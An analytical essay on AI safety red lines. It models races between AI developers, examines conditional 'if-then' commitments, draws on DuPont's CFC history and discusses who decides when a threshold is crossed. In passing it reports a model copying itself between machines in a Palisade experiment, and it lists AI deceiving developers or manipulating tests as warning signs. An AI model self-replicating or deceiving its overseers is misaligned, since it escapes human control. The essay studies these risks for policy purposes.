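The statements are also vague about which rivals the worried developers fear. Anthropic may doubt that OpenAI would keep a promise to slow down, even though OpenAI shares many of its concerns. Or it may expect a company that sees no danger to go ahead whatever anyone promises. Disagreement causes the pressure only in the second case. Two mathematical models of AI races help separate these possibilities, because in both the rivals agree completely about the danger.

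### A race between rivals who agree

The first model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, has two rivals close to building artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys it first takes the whole prize. Both think it will be safe with probability π. If it isn't, the catastrophe hits both equally.

Call the prize V, the cost of the catastrophe D and the cost of deploying I. The two expected payoffs are:

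- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better by πV − I, however large the damage would be. The table shows an example with a prize of 25, a deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety.

| Cost of catastrophe | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of going first |
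|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −190 | −200 | 10 |

Both rivals expect to lose by deploying, but each expects to lose more by letting the other deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, a developer will race for any prize above 12.5, but racing is worth the risk only above 37.5 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, or above 262.5 if the loss is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger without making either developer less willing to race.

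This contradicts the argument that fear of catastrophe makes red lines redundant, even though neither developer in the model is a skeptic. But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't, so the model leaves out the possibility that neither deploys and both get zero. If a red line reliably stopped both, each would prefer zero to −10 and welcome the rule.

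Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. A developer could put up a large deposit that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could share the prize with the loser. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a deposit of 200 or a 40% share for the loser would make the rivals wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them combined. Tan acknowledges that nobody could afford the deposit for a true global catastrophe.

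Verification helps in this model too, but only for a while. A leader that can see that its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. But a developer that sees its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first.

Disagreement can make this race worse, though not through skeptics. Suppose each rival thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. The advantage of going first then rises from 10 to 20 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and to 110 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. The developers that most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan gives Anthropic as an example. Amodei rejects this description in his November essay, saying his strategy is to set an example, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On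 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is doing both, and that its speed makes others go faster.

The model fits today's AI market poorly in that several companies sell similar AI systems, and the second-best one still earns a lot of money. If the loser in the example could expect 30% of the prize, a developer would race only for prizes above about 31, rather than above 12.5. The model is more relevant to self-improving AI, where a small lead might become permanent.

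### When fear makes pausing rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of two countries trying to build superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe.

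The harm from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out in this model because waiting reduces the danger, which it doesn't do in Tan's model. A country that fears catastrophe enough will therefore wait.

How much fear is enough depends on how close the race is. Suppose two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence would require. Let the value of winning safely be 1. The formulas in the paper then give three ranges for the cost of a catastrophe:

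| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If both governments agreed, and accepted the 15% figure, each would pause without a treaty. The middle range is an assurance gap, because the countries agree about the danger and would both rather pause, but could still end up racing.

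When one country is ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both acted alike, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then pauses even if its rival doesn't, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An outsider would think it doubted the danger, although it shares the leader's beliefs. This complicates Xu Zhijun's advice that Chinese companies should catch up first. He thinks they don't yet feel the danger, but a company that fully felt it might also try to catch up first.

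Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas allow a rough estimate of the effect of disagreement. Suppose one of two evenly matched countries believed that racing carried a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, but sped up its progress just as much. That country would join a pause only if a catastrophe were more than about 38 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. It would pause alone only if a catastrophe were more than about 171 times as bad.

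They believe governments increasingly recognize how harmful it would be to lose control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows people are concerned, but not that any government would give up a lead. The model is also about countries, not companies, which usually have more rivals and less time.

### Three developers at a red line

Neither model contains a skeptic. A small invented example can show what happens when one joins two worried developers. Developers A, B and C are deciding whether to cross a red line, and the rules are:

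- A catastrophe would cost each developer 100. It is equally likely whether one developer crosses or all three do.
- A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40%, B thinks it is 30%, and C thinks it is 1%.
- The developers that cross share a prize of 30. One that holds back while another crosses gets nothing.
- If all three hold back, each gets 5.

The table shows what each developer expects to get, according to its own estimate of the danger. For example, if C crosses alone, it expects 30 minus 1% of 100, or 29, and A expects to lose 40% of 100, or 40.

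| Who crosses | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | −10 | −30 | −1 |
| Only B | −40 | 0 | −1 |
| Only C | −40 | −30 | 29 |
| A and B | −25 | −15 | −1 |
| A and C | −25 | −30 | 14 |
| B and C | −40 | −15 | 14 |
| All three | −30 | −20 | 9 |

If everyone is holding back, A and B don't want to cross, because A would fall from 5 to −10 and B from 5 to 0. But C would rise from 5 to 29, so it crosses.

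A must then choose between −40 if it holds back and −25 if it follows C. It still thinks crossing the line is extremely dangerous, but C is already running that risk, and A would only lose its share of the prize by holding back. B makes the same calculation and follows too. Once all three have crossed, A expects −30 and B expects −20, although both would have had 5 if everyone had held back.

A's decision to follow is a small example of the suicide region. Following gains A half the prize, or 15, even if a catastrophe would cost 1,000. But the cost of a catastrophe does affect who crosses first. The disagreement starts the race, and the developers that were worried all along then join it for the reason Tan's model describes.

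This also differs from the unilateralist's curse because the least worried developer changes what the others do. In the unilateralist's curse, that developer takes a step while the others continue to hold back.

### What happens when a rule binds C

If a red line reliably stops C, only A and B have a choice. Neither wants to cross while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is now stable. A rule that bound only A and B would not reduce the risk, because C would still cross and, in this example, one crossing is enough to create all of it.

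But A and B could still both cross. If A expects B to cross, A will cross too, because crossing yields −25 and holding back yields −40. The same is true of B. Stopping C therefore removes the belief gap but leaves an assurance gap, because neither A nor B can be sure the other will hold back.

If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then A expects 5q − 40(1 − q) from holding back and −10q − 25(1 − q) from crossing. Holding back is better for A if q is above 50%. For B, the same calculation gives 75%. B is less worried, so it needs more assurance, because it has more to gain from crossing and less to fear. Each developer's doubts can also increase the other's, since A may trust B and still cross because it suspects that B doesn't trust A.

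The figures also apply to enforcement against C. Even if B is certain that A will hold back, B will do the same only if it thinks the rule has at least a 75% chance of stopping C. So a red line that C could probably evade would not restrain B, even though B fully supports it.

### If each extra crosser adds risk

The example so far assumes that one crossing is as dangerous as three. That is roughly true of uplift but less true of autonomous replication.

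If each crossing instead carries a separate chance of catastrophe, A puts the total risk at 40% when one developer crosses, 64% when two do and 78.4% when three do. B puts it at 30%, 51% and 65.7%, and C at 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Who crosses | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | −10 | −30 | −1 |
| Only B | −40 | 0 | −1 |
| Only C | −40 | −30 | 29 |
| A and B | −49 | −36 | −2 |
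| A and C | −49 | −51 | 13 |
| B and C | −64 | −36 | 13 |
| All three | −68.4 | −55.7 | 7 |

In this version, C still crosses, but A and B no longer follow, because joining C would lower A's payoff from −40 to −49 and B's from −30 to −36. The red line only has to bind C, the skeptic. Crossing is always worse for A and B, so they will hold back whether or not they trust each other.

The result depends on how much risk each extra crosser adds. The first developer to follow C gains 15 from the prize, so it will follow if its crossing adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk. A third developer would gain only 10, so it will join if its crossing adds less than 10 points. If each extra crosser adds between 10 and 15 points, either A or B follows C and the other stays back.

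### Which gap each developer has

C needed a rule because it thought the danger was small, but a developer can need one for other reasons. With the payoffs in the first version of the example, a developer's estimate of the danger determines which gap it has:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | If the others hold back | Prefers that | What the red line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | It crosses | Everyone crosses | Stops it from acting on its low estimate (belief gap) |
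| 5% to 25% | It crosses | Everyone holds back | Stops it from taking a prize it knows to be dangerous (incentive gap) |
| Above 25% | It holds back | Everyone holds back | Gives it confidence that the others will stop (assurance gap) |

Axios called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does better by defecting even though all would be better off cooperating. In the example, the term fits only developers in the middle band. If all three put the danger at 20%, they would agree that it was serious and prefer to stop together, but each would still cross. Developers in the top band don't want to cross unless somebody else does.

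The middle band also shows why binding the most skeptical developer may not be enough. If B estimated the danger at 20% instead of 30%, it would cross even if a rule stopped C, because crossing alone would be worth 10 and holding back only 5. A would then follow B.

The boundaries between the bands depend on how much each developer would lose in a catastrophe. If each would lose 1,000, the boundaries would fall to 0.5% and 2.5%. C, whose estimate is 1%, would then be in the middle band and would prefer a rule that stopped everyone. If each would lose 10,000, C would hold back as long as the others did. So a developer with a low estimate isn't always a skeptic in the sense that matters here, since it may judge the danger accurately but bear too little of the loss.

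For example, a catastrophe might do 10,000 units of damage to the world but only 100 to C. Since C thinks the chance is 1%, it would expect to do 100 units of damage for a prize of 30. C would stop if it had to bear all of the damage, so this is partly an incentive gap. A developer that put the chance at one in a million would go ahead even then, which is purely a belief gap.

### How much the line costs a worried developer

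The example assumes that every developer that crosses the line gets an equal share of a large prize, but the gain from crossing varies a great deal among real red lines. Very few paying customers want help making a biological weapon. A worried developer that blocks such help annoys some researchers and spends money on filters, but keeps nearly all of its business. Removing the filters would also risk lawsuits and the loss of staff, which could easily outweigh the small gain.

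Anthropic and OpenAI added their biological safeguards without waiting for an agreement, and kept them while other companies published open-weight models. By the reasoning in the first version of the example, they should have followed the less careful companies, because attackers could already use those companies' models. Since they didn't, the main thing missing for uplift is a rule for developers that see less danger. The claim that red lines matter chiefly because they bind skeptics is strongest for uplift.

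Self-improvement is at the other extreme. "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essays are mostly about the overall speed of AI progress, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers, investors and influence over everyone else. Worried developers have not slowed down much on their own, apart from OpenAI's partial pause in training after the Hugging Face attack. But their statements about competitive pressure are weak evidence about narrower prohibitions, which would put them at much less of a disadvantage.

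The red line on autonomous replication falls between these. Keeping a model from copying itself to other computers mostly takes good security, which companies want anyway. But the Beijing wording also covers self-improvement, and limiting that could slow a company's most valuable research. A worried developer might accept the limit on copying even if others don't, but insist on assurance that they will comply before it limits self-improvement.

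Whether a red line binds skeptical developers matters most when the others would give up little by complying. If they would give up a lot, a worried developer also has to know that the rule will bind other worried developers. Some rivals, such as Meta under Zuckerberg, oppose a coordinated slowdown for reasons that don't depend on whether they believe in the danger, so a rule aimed only at skeptics might miss them.

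### What would count against the claim

If no developer capable of crossing a particular red line doubts the danger, the claim fails for that line, and the rule can matter only by closing the other two gaps. LeCun and Huang, the two people who most clearly reject the danger, don't run companies that build frontier language models. An absence of capable skeptics is more plausible for self-improvement at the frontier, which takes enormous computing power, than for publishing a model that helps with biological weapons.

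The view that red lines matter chiefly because they bind skeptical developers would also be weakened if a skeptic changed its mind and carried on as before. If a convincing demonstration of replication raised a skeptical developer's risk estimate from 1% to 40% and it didn't change course, its low estimate would not have been the reason it kept going. Tan predicts this, arguing that even a serious accident would not slow the race as long as the winner took everything. OpenAI's pause in training counts slightly against that prediction, but the company resumed releasing new models within weeks.

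A third test would be how the worried developers behaved once a rule reliably stopped the skeptics. If they held back without inspecting one another, the claim would look right. If they kept crossing the red line until they could verify each other's restraint, the assurance gap would have been at least as important. If they kept crossing it even after they could verify each other's restraint, their critics would have been right about their incentives.

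## Why would a skeptic accept a red line?

A skeptical developer could accept a red line on a danger it considers remote because it would expect to lose very little by following it. It might also accept if it were paid to, or if it expected a harsher rule otherwise. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, backed international limits on them while still saying it saw no immediate hazard.

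A treaty binds only the states that join it, so their consent matters. If a skeptical company's government joins and passes the necessary law, the company has to comply whatever it thinks of the danger, although it can lobby, sue or move abroad. But a government may share its developers' doubts, and no higher authority can impose the rule on it.

The American government has been close to the skeptics' position. In September 2026 Trump's adviser David Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). Trump was saying at the time that AI needed no regulation, a view Noah called foolish in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). A red line that needed American consent would have had to appeal to people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

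### Rules that apply only if the danger appears

One way to win a skeptic's consent is to make the rule conditional. Holden Karnofsky describes such rules in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. The companies' capability thresholds work this way, and Karnofsky wants regulators to enforce similar rules eventually. He has a stake in the idea, since he helped develop it and now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*).

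In his main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. In a footnote he suggests this might mean a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. That is much more specific than the companies' own policies, which refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help. A developer whose model met the trigger could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

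Karnofsky thinks a red line could be a compromise between people who expect the ability that triggers it soon and people who expect that ability much later or never. The first group would expect important safeguards before long, while the second would expect to do little more than run tests.

Suppose a red line would cost a developer $5 billion in delays if its trigger were met, and testing for the trigger costs $50 million. A skeptic who puts the chance of meeting the trigger at 1% expects to pay $100 million in total. An immediate ban on the same work would cost the full $5 billion, so the skeptic should much prefer the red line. A worried developer who puts the chance at 40% expects to pay about $2 billion, but also thinks the red line helps protect against a catastrophe.

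Business negotiators use the same idea. When the seller of a company expects large profits and the buyer doesn't, they can agree that the buyer will pay extra only if the company earns them. According to *Contingent Contract*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, such deals let people "live with" their differences because each side bets on its own prediction. They can also expose bluffing, since people who have been truthful should be happy to take the bet, as the Program's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* points out. If a developer calls autonomous replication science fiction but refuses a rule that only replication would trigger, it either expects the rule to apply more broadly or is less sure than it sounds.

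An if-then commitment restricts a skeptical developer if its prediction is wrong but gives it nothing if the prediction is right. Governments could reward the developer for being right by letting the rule expire after, say, five years unless they renewed it, or by relaxing other regulations for as long as nobody met the trigger.

Negotiators also have to be willing to look for such a deal. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are less likely to find one when their concern for the relationship and their accountability to others are out of balance. This may describe diplomats who answer to suspicious governments and have little stake in getting along.

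### What the skeptic could still lose

The calculation above assumes that the tests are accurate. If each new model instead has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten models is about 40%, and the skeptic's expected cost rises from $100 million to about $2.1 billion. Karnofsky acknowledges that a model can look dangerous because it has memorized similar tasks. He also recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards start when a model is getting close to the dangerous ability. The buffer lowers the risk of missing the danger, but a skeptic would expect it to cause more needless interruptions.

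*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a large buffer. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. She thinks Washington and Beijing should negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go, and should agree in advance on warning signs such as AI doing more AI research by itself, attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. She is right that waiting for a model to replicate could be too late. But a skeptic could reasonably expect some of these signs within months, so the rule would no longer look like a minor restriction. Making the trigger earlier therefore reassures the worried side but gives a skeptic less reason to sign.

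A skeptic may also expect a trigger to be met soon but think it harmless. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that models will soon copy themselves across the internet, but thinks the copies would only be a nuisance. That person expects to pay about $3 billion for no benefit. Conditional rules therefore appeal to people who doubt that a danger is near, but much less to those who doubt that it would be serious. A trigger that required both replication and resistance to removal might appeal to more of the second group, because the skeptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration said that a demonstration of both would worry them.

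Inspections require developers to pay for tests, admit outsiders and risk leaks of commercial secrets, even if nobody ever meets the trigger. A skeptic may also fear that a narrow rule will expand once the inspectors and legal powers exist.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post from the worried side on the forum LessWrong, imagines the triggers people might have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives its developers. It argues that models have already met or nearly met them, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to in 2020. This is a reason to write triggers down early, while skeptics still expect them to impose little burden. But even a written trigger may not last, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's retreat on replication showed.

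### Paying for consent

If a skeptic still expects to lose from a red line, the developers who expect to gain could compensate the skeptic. In the previous section's example, developers A and B are worried, C is a skeptic, and all three end up crossing the line. The table shows how each would judge a switch to all three holding back, in the version of the example where one crossing is as dangerous as three.

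| Developer | Change in income | Expected catastrophe avoided | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 40 | +35 |
| B | −5 | 30 | +25 |
| C | −5 | 1 | −4 |

A and B together gain 60 by their own estimates, and C loses only 4. If A and B each paid C 3, all three would be better off without anyone having to change their mind about the danger.

Paying C to accept the red line is difficult, partly because A and B's gains are mostly relief from a risk, which they can't spend. After the move each has an income of 5, so together they could pay C at most 10. That would cover C's loss of 4, but C would be tempted to take the payment and then cross the line alone, which would raise its payoff from 5 to 29. A payment slightly above 4 would still work if A and B could immediately stop paying and follow C across. If C could take the whole prize before they reacted, they would have to offer more than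 24, and they have only 10.

A and B would also each prefer the other to pay. Nobody can observe C's real estimate of the danger, so a developer that had no intention of crossing the line could pose as a skeptic to collect the money. Regular payments would reward companies for dismissing the danger and attract new ones seeking payment. Finally, paying a rival to keep a product off the market is likely to break competition law.

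Governments can avoid some of these problems by paying each other, as they did in 1990 over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how developing countries objected that industrialized countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. CFC use was growing quickly in developing countries, so the treaty could have failed without them. The industrialized countries set up a fund to help them and promised access to the new technology, but refused to make companies license it. The developing countries objected mainly to the cost, so the fund shows that money can persuade reluctant governments to agree, but not that it can persuade governments that doubt the danger.

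### Why DuPont changed its position

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce CFCs.

DuPont answered with something like an if-then commitment. In June 1975 it advertised in the *New York Times* that it would stop producing CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, contrasts this with a trade magazine's report two weeks later that the company's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale". The promise did not specify what evidence would be reputable enough, and DuPont kept making CFCs.

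American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans, but most European governments did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It abandoned the work around 1980, when the threat of wider regulation faded. New scientific reports soon lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

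In 1985 British scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modeled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. It still believed that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard", but said that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. It also said that only cooperation between countries would be effective.

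In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% reduction, although DuPont had not agreed to deep cuts. Ted Parson, a historian of the negotiations quoted in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), says the American companies felt they were "being punished for their good deed" of accepting a mild limit. In the AI debate, a skeptic who fears that a rule will widen could point to this case.

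DuPont's final change of position on CFCs took less than three weeks. In February 1988 three US senators asked the company to stop making them (*Additional Dates of Interest*). On March 4 its chairman refused, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. Less than two weeks later an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

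### Evidence, substitutes and expected regulation

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports this account, since new measurements are the obvious reason for reversing a refusal within three weeks. But the science explains DuPont's actions in 1986 less well, because scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole and the company itself was stressing how much remained uncertain.

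A popular alternative explanation is that DuPont already had substitutes to sell. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe add that CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

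Parson replies that the important technical advances came after the decision to cut CFCs by half, and that companies made them because they expected the restrictions. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected that if companies could develop substitutes so quickly after 1986, the problem must have been technologically trivial (*Lost in Ozone Again* (2011)). Reports from the time mostly support Parson. When DuPont announced the phase-out, its main substitutes were still at least five years away, and another promising chemical had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont did have good candidates and a strong research department, but it had known about the main candidates for a decade, so substitutes can't explain the timing on their own.

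Expected regulation better explains the timing of DuPont's shift in 1986. Its environmental manager believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Under a purely American law, European producers could have kept selling, as they had in the 1970s, whereas a treaty would bind them too. DuPont's research spending also followed the threat of regulation. It stopped when the threat receded, restarted in 1986, and reached more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

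Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary. The three were also connected, because the ozone hole made regulation likely, which made substitutes worth developing. DuPont overestimated the cost of the phase-out. In January 1990 it warned that ending CFC production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (Cry Wolf Project). In October 1991, after learning that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, it chose 1996 as its own deadline (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)).

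DuPont backed a limit before it accepted that there was any immediate danger, which is encouraging for AI. A skeptical AI developer might do the same if it expected its own government to act, wanted foreign rivals to face the same rule, and could still make money afterwards. The last condition is easy to meet for biological weapons, because a model that refuses to help with them is a good substitute for one that doesn't. It is much harder to meet for self-improvement, because a company that stops pursuing it has nothing comparable to sell.

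The damage to the ozone layer was also measurable early on. The layer thinned by a few percent, scientists confirmed the cause, and governments still had time to act. An AI catastrophe might not begin with such a small, unambiguous loss.

### Is it legitimate to bind people who may be right?

Some skeptics will refuse every bargain, and governments can then bind them only by law. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that government action can destroy economic value or coerce people who doubt the risks, and that "there is some chance they are right". He also accepts that regulations often backfire. He therefore wanted to start with limited rules and add stronger ones only if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

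The objection is strong. Nobody has died in an AI catastrophe of the kind red lines are meant to prevent, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. A government that forbids a company's work because of a forecast takes a side in that disagreement, and the company can't clear itself by waiting for the forecast to turn out wrong.

Allowing the work that a red line would forbid also takes a side in the disagreement. If a skeptical developer is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Most countries forbid drunk driving even for drivers who are confident they can drive safely, because they could hurt other people.

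How sure a government should be of a risk before imposing a rule depends on how much harm the rule would do if it proved unnecessary. If the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the skeptics are right, the rule is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm of imposing it needlessly. A ban on helping people make biological weapons passes that test easily, because the ban itself would do so little harm. A ban on all frontier research might also pass if human survival is valued highly enough. This is a weakness of the method, since a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any restriction. Amodei rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake. Governments can reduce the problem by keeping rules narrow, giving them an end date and letting companies appeal.

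Amodei's position has since become stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that the risks "are clearly here" and that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He would limit this power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He grants that regulators often lack the information they need, so he proposes testing by qualified outsiders.

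A skeptical developer also has better reason to obey a law passed by an elected legislature than a limit designed by its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning that race.

### LeCun's and Sacks's objections

LeCun, who calls Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin), thinks that competent engineering will prevent incidents and that gradual progress leaves time to react. If so, a conditional rule should barely affect careful companies. Whether there is time to react also depends on how fast governments move. They took 13 years to agree on a treaty after the first warning about CFCs, and they might not have that long with AI, even if it improves gradually.

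His concern about open-weight models is harder to answer. A rule that a closed-model company could satisfy with better filters might prevent open-weight developers from releasing their models at all. Karnofsky sees a case for such a ban once a model meets the weapons trigger, but he accepts that some risks may justify stricter security for closed models but not a ban on open ones.

Sacks argues that companies worried about AI don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is a fair challenge to their sincerity, but in the three-developer example, A and B can't remove the danger by stopping, because C still crosses the red line.

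David Sacks has also described the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But a danger can be real even if a company hopes to profit from the response to it. DuPont hoped to profit from the ban on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

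Sacks's most practical objection is that the costs of safety rules would fall on smaller companies and favor rich ones. He raised it in November against a proposal to apply such rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Governments could raise the threshold or pay for the tests. But a threshold near the level of the leading models would probably exempt Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that copied itself from machine to machine in Palisade's experiment.

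## How can a red line be written so that developers do not judge their own cases?

A red line keeps developers from judging their own cases if someone else sets the test, the pass mark and the consequences before the results are known. None of the main arrangements in place in December 2026 fully meets this standard. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and new laws in Europe and the United States give officials or auditors a role, but the developer usually makes the first decision about whether its model has reached a threshold, and often makes the final decision too.

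### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterward.

A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, but it is easier to follow and apply. Rules are therefore most useful when similar cases come up often. By that reasoning, a standard suits frontier AI better, since developers release few frontier models and each one is different.

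But under a standard, the developer has to interpret the words first. A skeptical developer can sincerely conclude that its model gives no "significant" uplift, and a court can correct that judgment only after the model is released. Correction after the fact doesn't work for a catastrophe as it does for speeding, where most mistakes are survivable and other drivers learn from the fine.

Rules make mistakes of their own. They forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, because nobody can foresee every case.

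Kaplow also treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from its timing. A regulator could apply a fairly vague standard to each model before release, much as drug agencies judge new medicines. The developer would submit a "safety case", which the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This takes the decision away from the developer without requiring a numerical threshold. However, the regulator needs enough experts to judge every model, and developers can't predict what it will decide.

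### Rewriting "no significant uplift"

The World Economic Forum article wants red lines to be well defined and measurable, and admits that advice on weapons is hard to define because its effect depends on what the user already knows. A testable line therefore has to specify the user as well as the amount of help. As an invented example, a regulator could replace "no significant uplift" with these terms:

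- The participants have a basic scientific education but no laboratory experience.
- They attempt a fixed set of safe laboratory tasks that resemble the steps a weapon maker would need.
- Half use the model, and half use only the internet, without AI.
- The developer may not release the model if it at least doubles the success rate.
- A laboratory chosen by the regulator runs the trial.

Two developers with the same results would get the same verdict, whatever they thought of the danger. They could also estimate in advance whether a model would pass. Outsiders could compare companies, which is almost impossible today because the companies' own policies are worded so vaguely.

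The new version also has drawbacks. It might fail a model that is simply a good laboratory tutor, and pass one that helps with chemical weapons or helps experts much more than beginners. The ratio can mislead too, because a model that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% would fail, while one that raises it from 30% to 55% would pass.

A trial of this kind also takes months, and a developer would have to wait for it. The regulator could reduce the delay by screening models with quick computer-based tests and running the laboratory trial only for those that did well.

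### A numerical limit that people still dispute

A developer that applies its own red line still judges its own case, even if the line includes a number. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, for example, has a numerical threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the test: the company meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

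In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

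METR then spent months investigating with much deeper access. Its November estimate was about 2 (range roughly 1.3 to 3), according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Any sharp limit will treat some nearly identical cases differently, and a factor of 2.01 is hardly more dangerous than 1.97. The larger problem is that a range from 1.3 to 3 doesn't settle whether the limit has been crossed. Somebody has to decide what follows from such a range, and in this case Anthropic did.

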